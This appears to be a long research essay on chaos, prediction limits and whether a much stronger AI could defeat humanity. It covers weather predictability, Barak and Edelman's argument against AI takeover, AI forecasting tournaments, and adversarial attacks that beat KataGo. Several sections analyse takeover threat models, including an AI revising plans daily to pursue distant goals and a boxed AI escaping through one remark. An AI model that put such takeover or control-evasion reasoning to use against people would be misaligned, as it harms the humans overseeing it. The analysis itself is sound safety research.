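Imagine two balls moving side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The angle between those directions is at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius, and the bounce doubles it. By the time the balls have crossed the gap L to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

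(2L/R) × d

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the distance grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Two balls that start an atom's width apart (10⁻¹⁰ metres) are at least 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. If one hits the centre of a disk, the other misses the disk.

Better aim can't solve this, because in quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position beyond a certain precision makes its velocity less certain.

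If errors grow exactly fivefold, an error of size e reaches 2 cm after log(2 cm / e) / log 5 bounces.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it but extends the prediction by only 4.3 bounces. In any system where errors multiply at a steady rate, the prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision, as Heninger and Aysja Johnson note in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*.

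Suppose one player can measure to a tenth of a millimetre and another to the width of an atom. Both can predict the first three bounces and neither can predict the thirteenth, but the second player has a very large advantage in predicting the bounces in between.

Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable. Nobody can predict where the ball will be after 20 bounces, but it may be possible to predict how often it hits each disk on average. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns, although in some systems the averages also change unpredictably.

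### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather is the best-studied chaotic system of practical importance. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) estimates that forecasts for the middle latitudes are useful for about ten days, and that measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately would extend that by as much as five days. Kerry Emanuel, a coauthor, told Penn State that the limit is around two weeks, close to what the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in the 1960s.

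In weather forecasting, unlike in pinball, even the logarithmic gains from better measurement eventually stop. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a conventional physics-based model from sets of slightly different starting conditions, reducing the differences in steps from the size of today's measurement errors to a thousandth of that. Down to about a tenth of today's errors, the forecast horizon grew logarithmically. Below that, each further reduction added less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

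This happens because the smallest errors grow fastest. In a region of thunderstorms, a tiny error can rearrange the clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The disturbance spreads, and after about two weeks it affects weather patterns the size of the planet. If one improvement in measurement extended the forecast by four days, the next by two, the next by one, and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days, however many improvements were made.

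Recent work with AI weather models seemed to contradict the two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used Google DeepMind's GraphCast to run a forecast from the recorded weather. They compared it with what happened, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Over 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer experiments, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

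Nobody could forecast this way in practice, because it requires knowing the outcome. But if the limit on prediction is two weeks, no starting conditions should give a good forecast for a month.

The adjustments may instead have made up for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement at four days was 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

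In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim reported an experiment that weakens their earlier conclusion. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. They are now less sure that the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit, because some of the improvement may be overfitting, meaning that the adjustments fit one stretch of weather without correcting a real error.

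AI models are also doubtful evidence about the limit because they don't seem to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. Selz and Craig tested six, and none did so in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as if forecasts could be extended indefinitely. In others, tiny errors grew quickly, but only because of rounding errors in the graphics chips. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar failure in four recent models. For now, about two weeks looks like the best estimate of the limit.

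### When more detail makes a forecast worse

AI weather models may forecast so well partly because they don't reproduce the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that models trained on coarse data learn the average influence of small-scale weather without the fast-growing errors that come with it.

Four versions of Pangu-Weather move forward in time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0. In another test, on a simple mathematical system with a few slow variables and many fast ones, a model trained on all the variables at every time step was about seven times less accurate at predicting the slow ones than a model trained on only the slow ones at wider intervals.

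So a forecaster with less detailed data could beat one with more, if the second used all of it. A stronger forecaster that understood the problem would ignore the extra detail. It would then match its rival, or beat it if it was better at choosing what to ignore.

### Barak and Edelman's argument

In 2022, two computer scientists used limits on prediction to argue that a very capable AI would not necessarily defeat humanity. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept for the sake of argument that AI will far surpass people in many fields. They also accept that some AI systems may have long-term goals of their own. Their argument has four steps:

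1. The further ahead a plan reaches, the less it benefits from superior information processing. Eventually, simple rules of thumb do as well as anything.
2. Running a company or a country, or taking over the world, depends on plans that reach that far.
3. For shorter tasks, such as engineering, hacking and securing computers, people can use AI systems that have only short-term goals.
4. An AI that is better at long-term planning would therefore have little advantage over people who have short-term AI to help them.

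Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They expect AI engineers to be far more useful than human ones, but they expect an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any. They don't predict that the firm with the human chief executive would win.

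Their main evidence for the first step is weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple ones by a wide margin at short horizons and by less as the horizon grows. They think macroeconomic forecasting follows the same pattern. They also cite Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters. He advises skipping questions that are so easy that a rule of thumb will do, or so unpredictable that even sophisticated statistical models can't beat random guesses, because effort helps most on the questions in between.

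This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for weather. Meteorologists have equations for the atmosphere and can measure how fast errors grow in their models, but nobody has such equations for an election or a war. If forecasters predict wars badly five years ahead, the reason may be chaos or a poor understanding of war, and only chaos would stop a stronger forecaster from doing better.

There is some evidence of chaos in people's brains. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), also by Heninger, reports that errors in chaotic networks of neurons grow on a timescale of less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even a nearly perfect copy would soon behave differently from the original. But Heninger notes that a lot of human behaviour is clearly predictable, partly because not every process in the brain is chaotic. A person's vote next year is easy to guess, for example,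 even if no forecaster could predict their exact words next Tuesday.

### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman also use data from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men who took a cognitive test for military service. They argue that if processing information were the key to long-term leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average. The table shows how far above average each group scored.

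| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

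The heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-term decisions need less cognitive skill than medium-term ones, such as those in medicine and law. At that pay, companies could presumably hire smarter chief executives if it were worth doing.

But doctors are also nowhere near three standard deviations above average, so the same test would imply that processing information isn't the key to medicine either. Chief executives of larger companies also score higher, which doesn't fit the argument, because a larger company surely requires planning for more people and further ahead.

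The gap between doctors and chief executives has other possible explanations. Doctors, unlike chief executives, have to pass difficult exams. Heninger suggests that intelligence may trade off against other qualities a chief executive needs, such as charisma. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay questioned whether they had sorted the jobs correctly, since scientists may pursue a research programme for decades while many companies think mainly about the next quarter.

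Even without these problems, average scores can't show how much a company would gain from a cleverer chief executive. That would require comparing how similar companies did under different chief executives. The groups' averages are also all within one standard deviation of each other, so the data provide very little evidence about an AI far outside the human range.

### Does the advantage fade to nothing?

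Heninger agrees with Barak and Edelman that chaos reduces the value of extra intelligence, but he writes that their argument "does not show that it is close to zero". People are bad at many things that don't seem to be inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

He also disputes that simple rules of thumb put everyone on the same level. Discovering which rules work and when to apply them can be very difficult. The average rainfall for a date is easy to look up, but no one has a table of how often a new kind of alliance holds together. The stronger agent may have better rules, even if it can't predict any particular event.

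The number of years a plan covers is also a poor measure of how predictable its outcome is. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while a pinball's path becomes unpredictable in seconds. Heninger therefore wants time horizons to account for how chaotic the system is. Some ten-year plans depend mostly on things that change slowly, such as how many 20-year-olds a country will have.

Other critics say that arguments from chaos would also rule out things people have already done. If chaos is common, and plans fail wherever there is chaos, then people shouldn't be able to carry out long-term plans, but they built railways and landed on the Moon. To argue that chaos limits AI without ruling out these achievements, one must also assume that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world, which is hard to defend while science is still advancing.

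Barak and Edelman can partly answer this, because they claim only that more intelligence adds little to long-term plans, not that such plans are impossible. But they still have to assume that people are already close to the best possible long-term planning, and the Swedish scores can't show that.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

Critics also attack the second step, the idea that long-term success requires long-term prediction. A player who can't predict a pinball's path can still keep the ball in play. Heninger himself observes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, avoiding the disks as much as they can.

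An agent that can intervene often enough doesn't even have to avoid the chaotic part. Suppose a player of the simplified game can measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm, and errors grow fivefold with each bounce. If the player corrects the ball's path after every bounce, the ball is never more than 0.5 mm off course, and the game can go on indefinitely. If the player corrects it every third bounce, the error reaches 12.5 mm, and a ball aimed at the centre of a disk still hits it. If the player corrects it only every fourth bounce, the error reaches 62.5 mm and the player loses control. So the player never has to predict more than three bounces ahead, however long the game lasts.

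Engineers use the same principle when they control the turbulent plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. A fast controller can use crude predictions and small corrections, while a slow one needs better predictions or more force. An agent can also prepare for several outcomes at once, as a city does when it builds a sea wall without being able to predict next year's storms.

Chaos rules out some plans. Heninger describes a popular story in which an AI locked in a box makes one remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, which sets off a chain of events that ends in human extinction. No intelligence could plan such a chain in advance, because errors would grow at every link. An AI that could keep watching and intervening wouldn't need to plan the whole chain, because it could aim for a distant goal and revise its plan every day, as human leaders do.

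A weaker agent can also use control, and it doesn't have to be clever to do so. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through weather that no forecaster could have predicted. If a stronger agent spreads a rumour to bring down a bank in six months, a central bank that checks on banks every week may undo the effect without noticing the plot. The stronger agent then has to keep intervening too, and the outcome depends on which side reacts faster and has more force. A weaker agent that is closer to the events could have the advantage in both.

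### Who has the short-term tools?

Barak and Edelman's third step matters most for a contest between two AI systems. In their example, the people have short-term AI as good as any their opponent can use, so the two sides are roughly equal at engineering, hacking and other short-term work. They differ only in long-term planning, where better reasoning supposedly helps little.

A weaker AI facing a stronger one usually has no such equality. It is likely to be worse at short-term work too, where Barak and Edelman say superior ability counts most. A stronger agent that couldn't predict more than a month ahead could still win month after month. Their argument would apply only if the weaker agent had access to tools as good as its opponent's, for example by renting the same coding and security systems.

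### A smaller lead is still a lead

Suppose two forecasters predict whether it will rain in a place where it rains on half the days. Each knows how often its forecasts are right and states that rate as its confidence. The percentages are invented, but the Brier scores are calculated from them.

| Days ahead | Stronger forecaster is right | Weaker forecaster is right | Stronger's Brier score | Weaker's Brier score |
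|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 85% | 0.048 | 0.128 |
| 7 | 80% | 65% | 0.160 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 0.228 | 0.248 |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The stronger forecaster's lead disappears by day 20, but the weaker one is never ahead. Adding unpredictable questions to a tournament doesn't put it ahead either. If 90 questions out of 100 are about day 20, both forecasters answer 50% to all of them and get the same score. The other ten questions decide the result, and although the weaker forecaster might win those by luck, it probably won't.

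In a conflict, unpredictable events help the weaker side, but they can't make it the favourite. Suppose the stronger side wins 70% of the engagements that depend on skill, and the rest are coin tosses. If half of all engagements are coin tosses, the stronger side wins 60% overall, and the weaker side has a 2% chance of winning most of 101 engagements. If nine in ten are coin tosses, the stronger side wins 52%, and the weaker side's chance rises to about 34%.

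The weaker forecaster can get ahead if the stronger one doesn't recognise the limit. If the stronger forecaster kept saying 80% or 20% about day 20 when it was guessing, its Brier score would be 0.34, against the weaker one's 0.25. Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days, detailed simulations of the weather do worse than historical averages, so a forecaster who only looks up the averages could beat one who relies on a supercomputer's simulations. The advantage would last only until the supercomputer's operators looked up the averages too.

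## Which AI forecasters win when strong and weak models compete?

AI systems of very different strength have been forecasting the same live questions since 2024 in FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the website Metaculus. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the tournament from January to April 2026, in which 173 AI forecasters, or bots, answered 297 questions on subjects such as car sales, elections and the price of petrol. Outside developers built 111 of the bots and competed for $50,000 in prizes, and Metaculus ran the rest.

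The bots had 90 minutes to answer each question. Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

Metaculus uses logarithms instead of squares to score forecasts. If two forecasters gave probabilities a and b to the outcome that occurred, the first one's head-to-head score is

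100 × ln(a/b)

If a bot gave 60% to an event that happened and a professional gave 75%, the bot would score −22. The main ranking uses the peer score, which compares each forecaster with all the others in a similar way, so 0 is average for that group. These scores penalize confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A bot loses 300 points if it gives 1% to something that happens and its rival gave 20%.

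### The same prompt for every model

Metaculus gave its own bots a standard prompt of about 30 lines, and most of the bots used the same news service, so they differed mainly in which model they ran. The table shows how some of them scored against each other.

| Model | Average peer score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning effort | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
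| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1, special prompt | 6.8 | 3.1 to 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2, default settings | 6.5 | 3.7 to 9.3 |
| GPT-5.1, default settings | 4.6 | 1.3 to 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.2 | −0.3 to 6.8 |

GPT-5.1 finished above GPT-5.2, which is newer and generally more capable. GPT-4.1 is eight months older than GPT-5.2 but matched it at default settings. But most of these scores are uncertain by three or four points in either direction, and Metaculus considers GPT-5.1's lead too small to call it the best.

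Over a wider range of models, general capability does predict rank. The whole interval for GPT-5.1 at high effort lies above the one for DeepSeek-R1, which came out ten months earlier. In a review of its own research, Metaculus puts GPT-5.1 about 16 points above GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and estimates that the best models gain about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, an uncertainty of four points equals more than four months of progress. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out one month apart, so a tournament of this size can't show which forecasts better.

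Chance is a less convincing explanation for the tie between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 came out eight months later and should have scored about seven points higher. It may have lost some of that advantage by reasoning too little. Metaculus tested eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight did better at higher effort. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from April 2025, scored 6.6 at high effort, two points more than GPT-5.1 at default settings.

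The special prompt, which Metaculus had optimised to bring GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to those of the site's users, probably wasn't what helped the model. In the fall 2025 tournament, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.8 points with this prompt and 4.7 with the standard one.

Claude Opus 4.5 is another exception. It is more capable in general than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both versions of Sonnet made the top 12 of Metaculus's own bots and neither version of Opus did. Among outside developers who answered a survey, those who used an Opus model did no better or worse than the rest.

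### What a better method adds

GPT-5.1 at high effort was the best of Metaculus's own bots but came 18th in the full tournament. All 17 bots above it were custom systems, which lead a model through many steps of research and forecasting. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points. Its developer says the bot runs several kinds of news search in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines several forecasts.

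GreeneiBot2's 18.9 can't be compared directly with GPT-5.1's 11.3, because the first was scored against the whole field and the second against Metaculus's own bots. Method also wasn't the only difference between them. Developers could switch to newer models during the season, and nine of the ten best bots in the survey used GPT-5.4. Of all the features in the survey, using GPT-5.4 was the most strongly associated with higher scores, though none of the associations was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of features it tested.

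The fall 2025 tournament more clearly separates the effect of a bot's method from the effect of its model. The five best custom bots running GPT-5 beat plain GPT-5 by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimates that a good custom system improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in models, so a developer with such a system could roughly match someone using a simple prompt on a model nine months newer. That advantage would disappear if the second developer also built a good system.

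Simple prompts used to be enough for a forecasting bot to rank near the top. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's bot with OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96. Most developers now use models near the frontier, and Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concludes that system design matters much more once everyone does. Prompting alone has not made a weaker model forecast as well as the best ones.

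Prize winners in the fall made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the other survey respondents, so part of the gain from a better method comes from more compute. Other improvements take almost no compute. Metaculus found that correcting bots' probabilities for their past over- or underconfidence improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. That equals the best models' yearly gain on ForecastBench, although the two figures come from different questions.

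Ordinary mistakes can outweigh all of these factors. One developer's bot confused two units of measurement and lost 80 points on a single question, more than four times GreeneiBot2's average score per question. The developer also estimated that the bot lost about 150 points by missing ten questions. A big budget doesn't seem necessary to do well, since hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring.

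### Ten good bots against 274

To compare bots with the professionals, Metaculus combined each side's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. It chose the ten best bots by their scores on questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot's luck on those questions wouldn't help it in the comparison.

The bot team's average head-to-head score against the professionals was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. On a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, those scores are equivalent to the bots giving it about 57% in 2025 and 69% in 2026. The professionals' lead in spring 2026 was not statistically significant, but the interval for the bots' score ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so the professionals could still have been ahead by nearly five points. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, though the bots' wins were often larger.

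The gap was smaller still in the summer tournament. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, with no significant change since spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The weaker bots probably share many of their errors, perhaps because they use similar models and read the same news. If their errors had been independent and equally likely in either direction, taking the median of 274 forecasts would have cancelled most of them. Adding more weak bots doesn't make up for their lower quality, but small teams help a little. In spring, the best bot on its own scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

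Individual professionals are also losing their lead. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. The Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, has had similar results. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer Cup and four more were in the top ten. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cups to exhibition matches. Each has only about 50 questions, so luck strongly affects the rankings.

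### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench has two kinds of question, in equal numbers. Dataset questions are built from templates and ask, for example, whether a share price or an economic statistic will have risen by a given date. Market questions come from four forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and many concern events that have no close precedent. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. AI systems have answered new sets since then, and the benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty.

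In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the best of these, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

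Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from two years earlier. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Some market questions were also easy to answer from statistics, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

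An earlier article, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can train for them. It also calculates that an average of about eight superforecasters answered each question, half Good Judgment's usual minimum.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters working at their best, but they don't show that the humans are still ahead. The old baseline may even favour the humans, because ForecastBench rates the difficulty of market questions by the market's own error. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, today's AI systems face a harder standard. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its comparison grows less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

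### Copying the market price

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices, which would let them score well without being able to forecast. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with these prices at 0.994, and 26 of the 122 were identical to them.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated this level of skill. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always answers 50% scores 50. The table shows Brier Index scores on market questions in August 2026 and the corresponding adjusted Brier scores.

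| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The test models had no access to news, and without the price they did little better than answering 50% every time. With the price they did far better, but a one-line program that repeats it would still beat them, even though the program is far less capable than any language model.

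Copying the market price works because the price already combines the information and reasoning of many traders. A stronger forecaster beats a copier only by as much as it improves on the price, and the price often leaves little room for improvement. On half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 3% and the true probability is 1%, even a forecaster that says exactly 1% improves on the price's Brier score by an average of only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004.

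Dominus tested whether any of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median, beat the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were clearly worse than the price and none was clearly better. This test was slightly harder than beating the price in the prompt, because the benchmark compares forecasts with the price on the day they are due, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt.

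Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Among the 90 forecasters that weren't clearly worse than the market, about two would be expected to do as well by chance. But other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to consider them separately. On their own, both beat the market significantly, and they may well have real skill that a copier lacks.

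Some other top systems seem to add much less. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. Dominus points out that this doesn't prove the entry copied the market, since a good forecaster will often agree with a good market.

The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on US interest rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the system did about as well as the market, and that its written reasoning showed it had relied heavily on market prices. A week before the September 2025 decision, Good Judgment's superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. Rates were cut, but one correct forecast can't show that the superforecasters were right to be certain.

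Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters had a better Brier score than Polymarket on 16 races, 0.086 to 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. A Republican win there would have widened the gap. But 16 races on one night aren't independent, and in several of them the superforecasters gained by being more confident than the market that the Democrat would win.

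### Small models trained to forecast

A developer can also train a small model specifically for forecasting. The model gives probabilities for questions whose answers are already known, and the training rewards it for probabilities closer to what happened. Metaculus reviewed several of these models, including Foresight-32B from Lightning Rod Labs, which has 32 billion parameters. On Metaculus questions kept out of its training, Foresight-32B had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better), while Qwen3-235B, a general model with about seven times as many parameters, scored 0.211. Foresight-32B also took first place on a live sports forecasting benchmark.

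The company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to forecast as well as Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute used similar methods to train another small model, OpenForecaster. Metaculus notes that none of the specialised models matched the best forecasting models of the time. Many of the tests also used past events, so leaked answers may have improved the scores.

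Foresight-32B did worse in an independent comparison. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested forecasting systems on past ForecastBench questions against a baseline with no language model. The baseline used market prices for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions. Foresight-32B scored 1.5 Brier Index points below it, a difference that could be due to chance. Murphy's own system, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the only one that beat the baseline significantly overall.

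That system searches the web in steps, and after each step the model updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against. Murphy ran it with three general models and also ran a version without the summary. The table shows their overall Brier Index.

| Model | Search only | Search and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | 70.8 |

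Gemini 3 Flash is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two did equally well with search only. Flash with the summary scored higher than Pro or GPT-5.4 without it. When both Gemini models had the summary, Pro led by about a point. Murphy tested whether the summary helped each model, not whether one model was better than another, so the order of the three could easily change with other questions. All three also received the market price, which accounted for a large part of their accuracy and made their scores more similar.

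### Results with money at stake

A forecaster who copies the market price can't profit. Buying at the price gains nothing on average if the price is right, and trading fees turn that into a loss. To make money reliably, an AI system has to use information that the price doesn't yet reflect.

Some developers say their AI forecasters have beaten markets. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Preseen's founder claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The company FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rises or falls. It acknowledged that this could be luck, but said it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

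If the figures are right and nobody added money along the way, luck alone is unlikely to explain the first result. A trader with no advantage will on average end with no more than the $35 it started with, whatever betting system it uses, so its chance of reaching $2 million is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about one in 57,000. One of Kalshi's many customers might be that lucky, but far fewer companies build AI forecasters. The 25% is harder to judge than the $2 million because companies that lost money are less likely to talk about it.

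A large profit doesn't prove that an AI system forecasts better than the best humans. A human trader may need hours to find one mispriced contract and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price moves. An AI system can check hundreds of markets a week and profit from many small pricing mistakes that a skilled human would also have noticed, given the time. Finance may also suit AI particularly well because it has so much data. Preseen's bot beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions.

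Like the insider in Kyle's model, these systems can profit only from worse-informed traders. Preseen's founder didn't expect to repeat the result over the next seven months, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi. Others with similar systems were starting to compete for what was left.

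## Can a weaker agent win by learning a stronger one's flaws?

If a stronger agent makes the same mistake whenever a certain position arises, a weaker one can win by learning to create that position, even if it doesn't play well otherwise. Researchers have used this method to beat Go programs far stronger than any human, which is the clearest known case of a weaker agent winning reliably.

The method began with simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used contests such as sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout between two humanoids. The robots had trained against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The researchers then stopped one robot, the victim, from learning and trained a new opponent only to beat it. New opponents could beat their victims after less than 3% as much training. They often won by getting the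 victim to change its movements slightly, without being good at the sport.

These robots were worse than people at football and wrestling, so they might have had these flaws only because they were not very capable. A program that plays far better than any human is a harder test.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to control more of it than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, combines a neural network with search and learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

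Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program started with a random network and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When a program that trains by self-play looks ahead, it uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies. The attacking program used KataGo's network instead. It could run that network on any position and read the output, but it had no access to the network's internal workings.

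Wang and colleagues started the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo, because an agent that loses every game learns very little from the results. Once the attacker was winning often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and eventually they let KataGo search more before each move.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by luring KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, though its training used only 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. Some Go players didn't consider these real wins. After KataGo was given a simple rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

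Wang and colleagues repeated the training with that rule in place, and the second attacker found a much more serious flaw. It won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 visits per move, but it still lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. With 10 million visits per move, about 17,000 times the attacker's 600, it lost 72% of 50 games. That much search would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

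Training the second attacker took 2,223 GPU days, or about three weeks on 100 graphics cards. This was about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Letting the attacker search beyond 600 visits didn't help it and may have made it slightly worse, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

### The ring

The second attacker gets KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole ring at once, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate collapses shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

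People don't have this blind spot, and amateurs beat the attacker easily. The Elo formula would turn the attacker's 97% score into a lead of about 600 points over KataGo, which would also put it far above every human professional. But the attacker is weaker than KataGo by any measure that covers many opponents.

Kellin Pelrine, a coauthor and the team's Go expert, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to carry out the same attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they searched 100,000 positions per move.

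A commenter on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objected that these human wins depended on a strategy that someone had already found with a lot of compute. The commenter was right, and this affects what we can conclude from the case. The attacking program was a poor Go player, but the people who trained it had a copy of KataGo, a large computing budget and a method about as sophisticated as KataGo's own. Once they had found the flaw, though, exploiting it took few resources, and other people soon used versions of the attack against several top programs.

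Wang and colleagues describe how another team, at about the same time as the KataGo attack, used this kind of training to beat a copy of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits per move.

### Do such circles disappear at the top?

KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the attacker, yet the attacker beats KataGo. Game theorists call this non-transitivity. Such cycles distort Elo ratings, as in Hamilton and colleagues' example, and also allow a weaker agent to beat a stronger one without luck.

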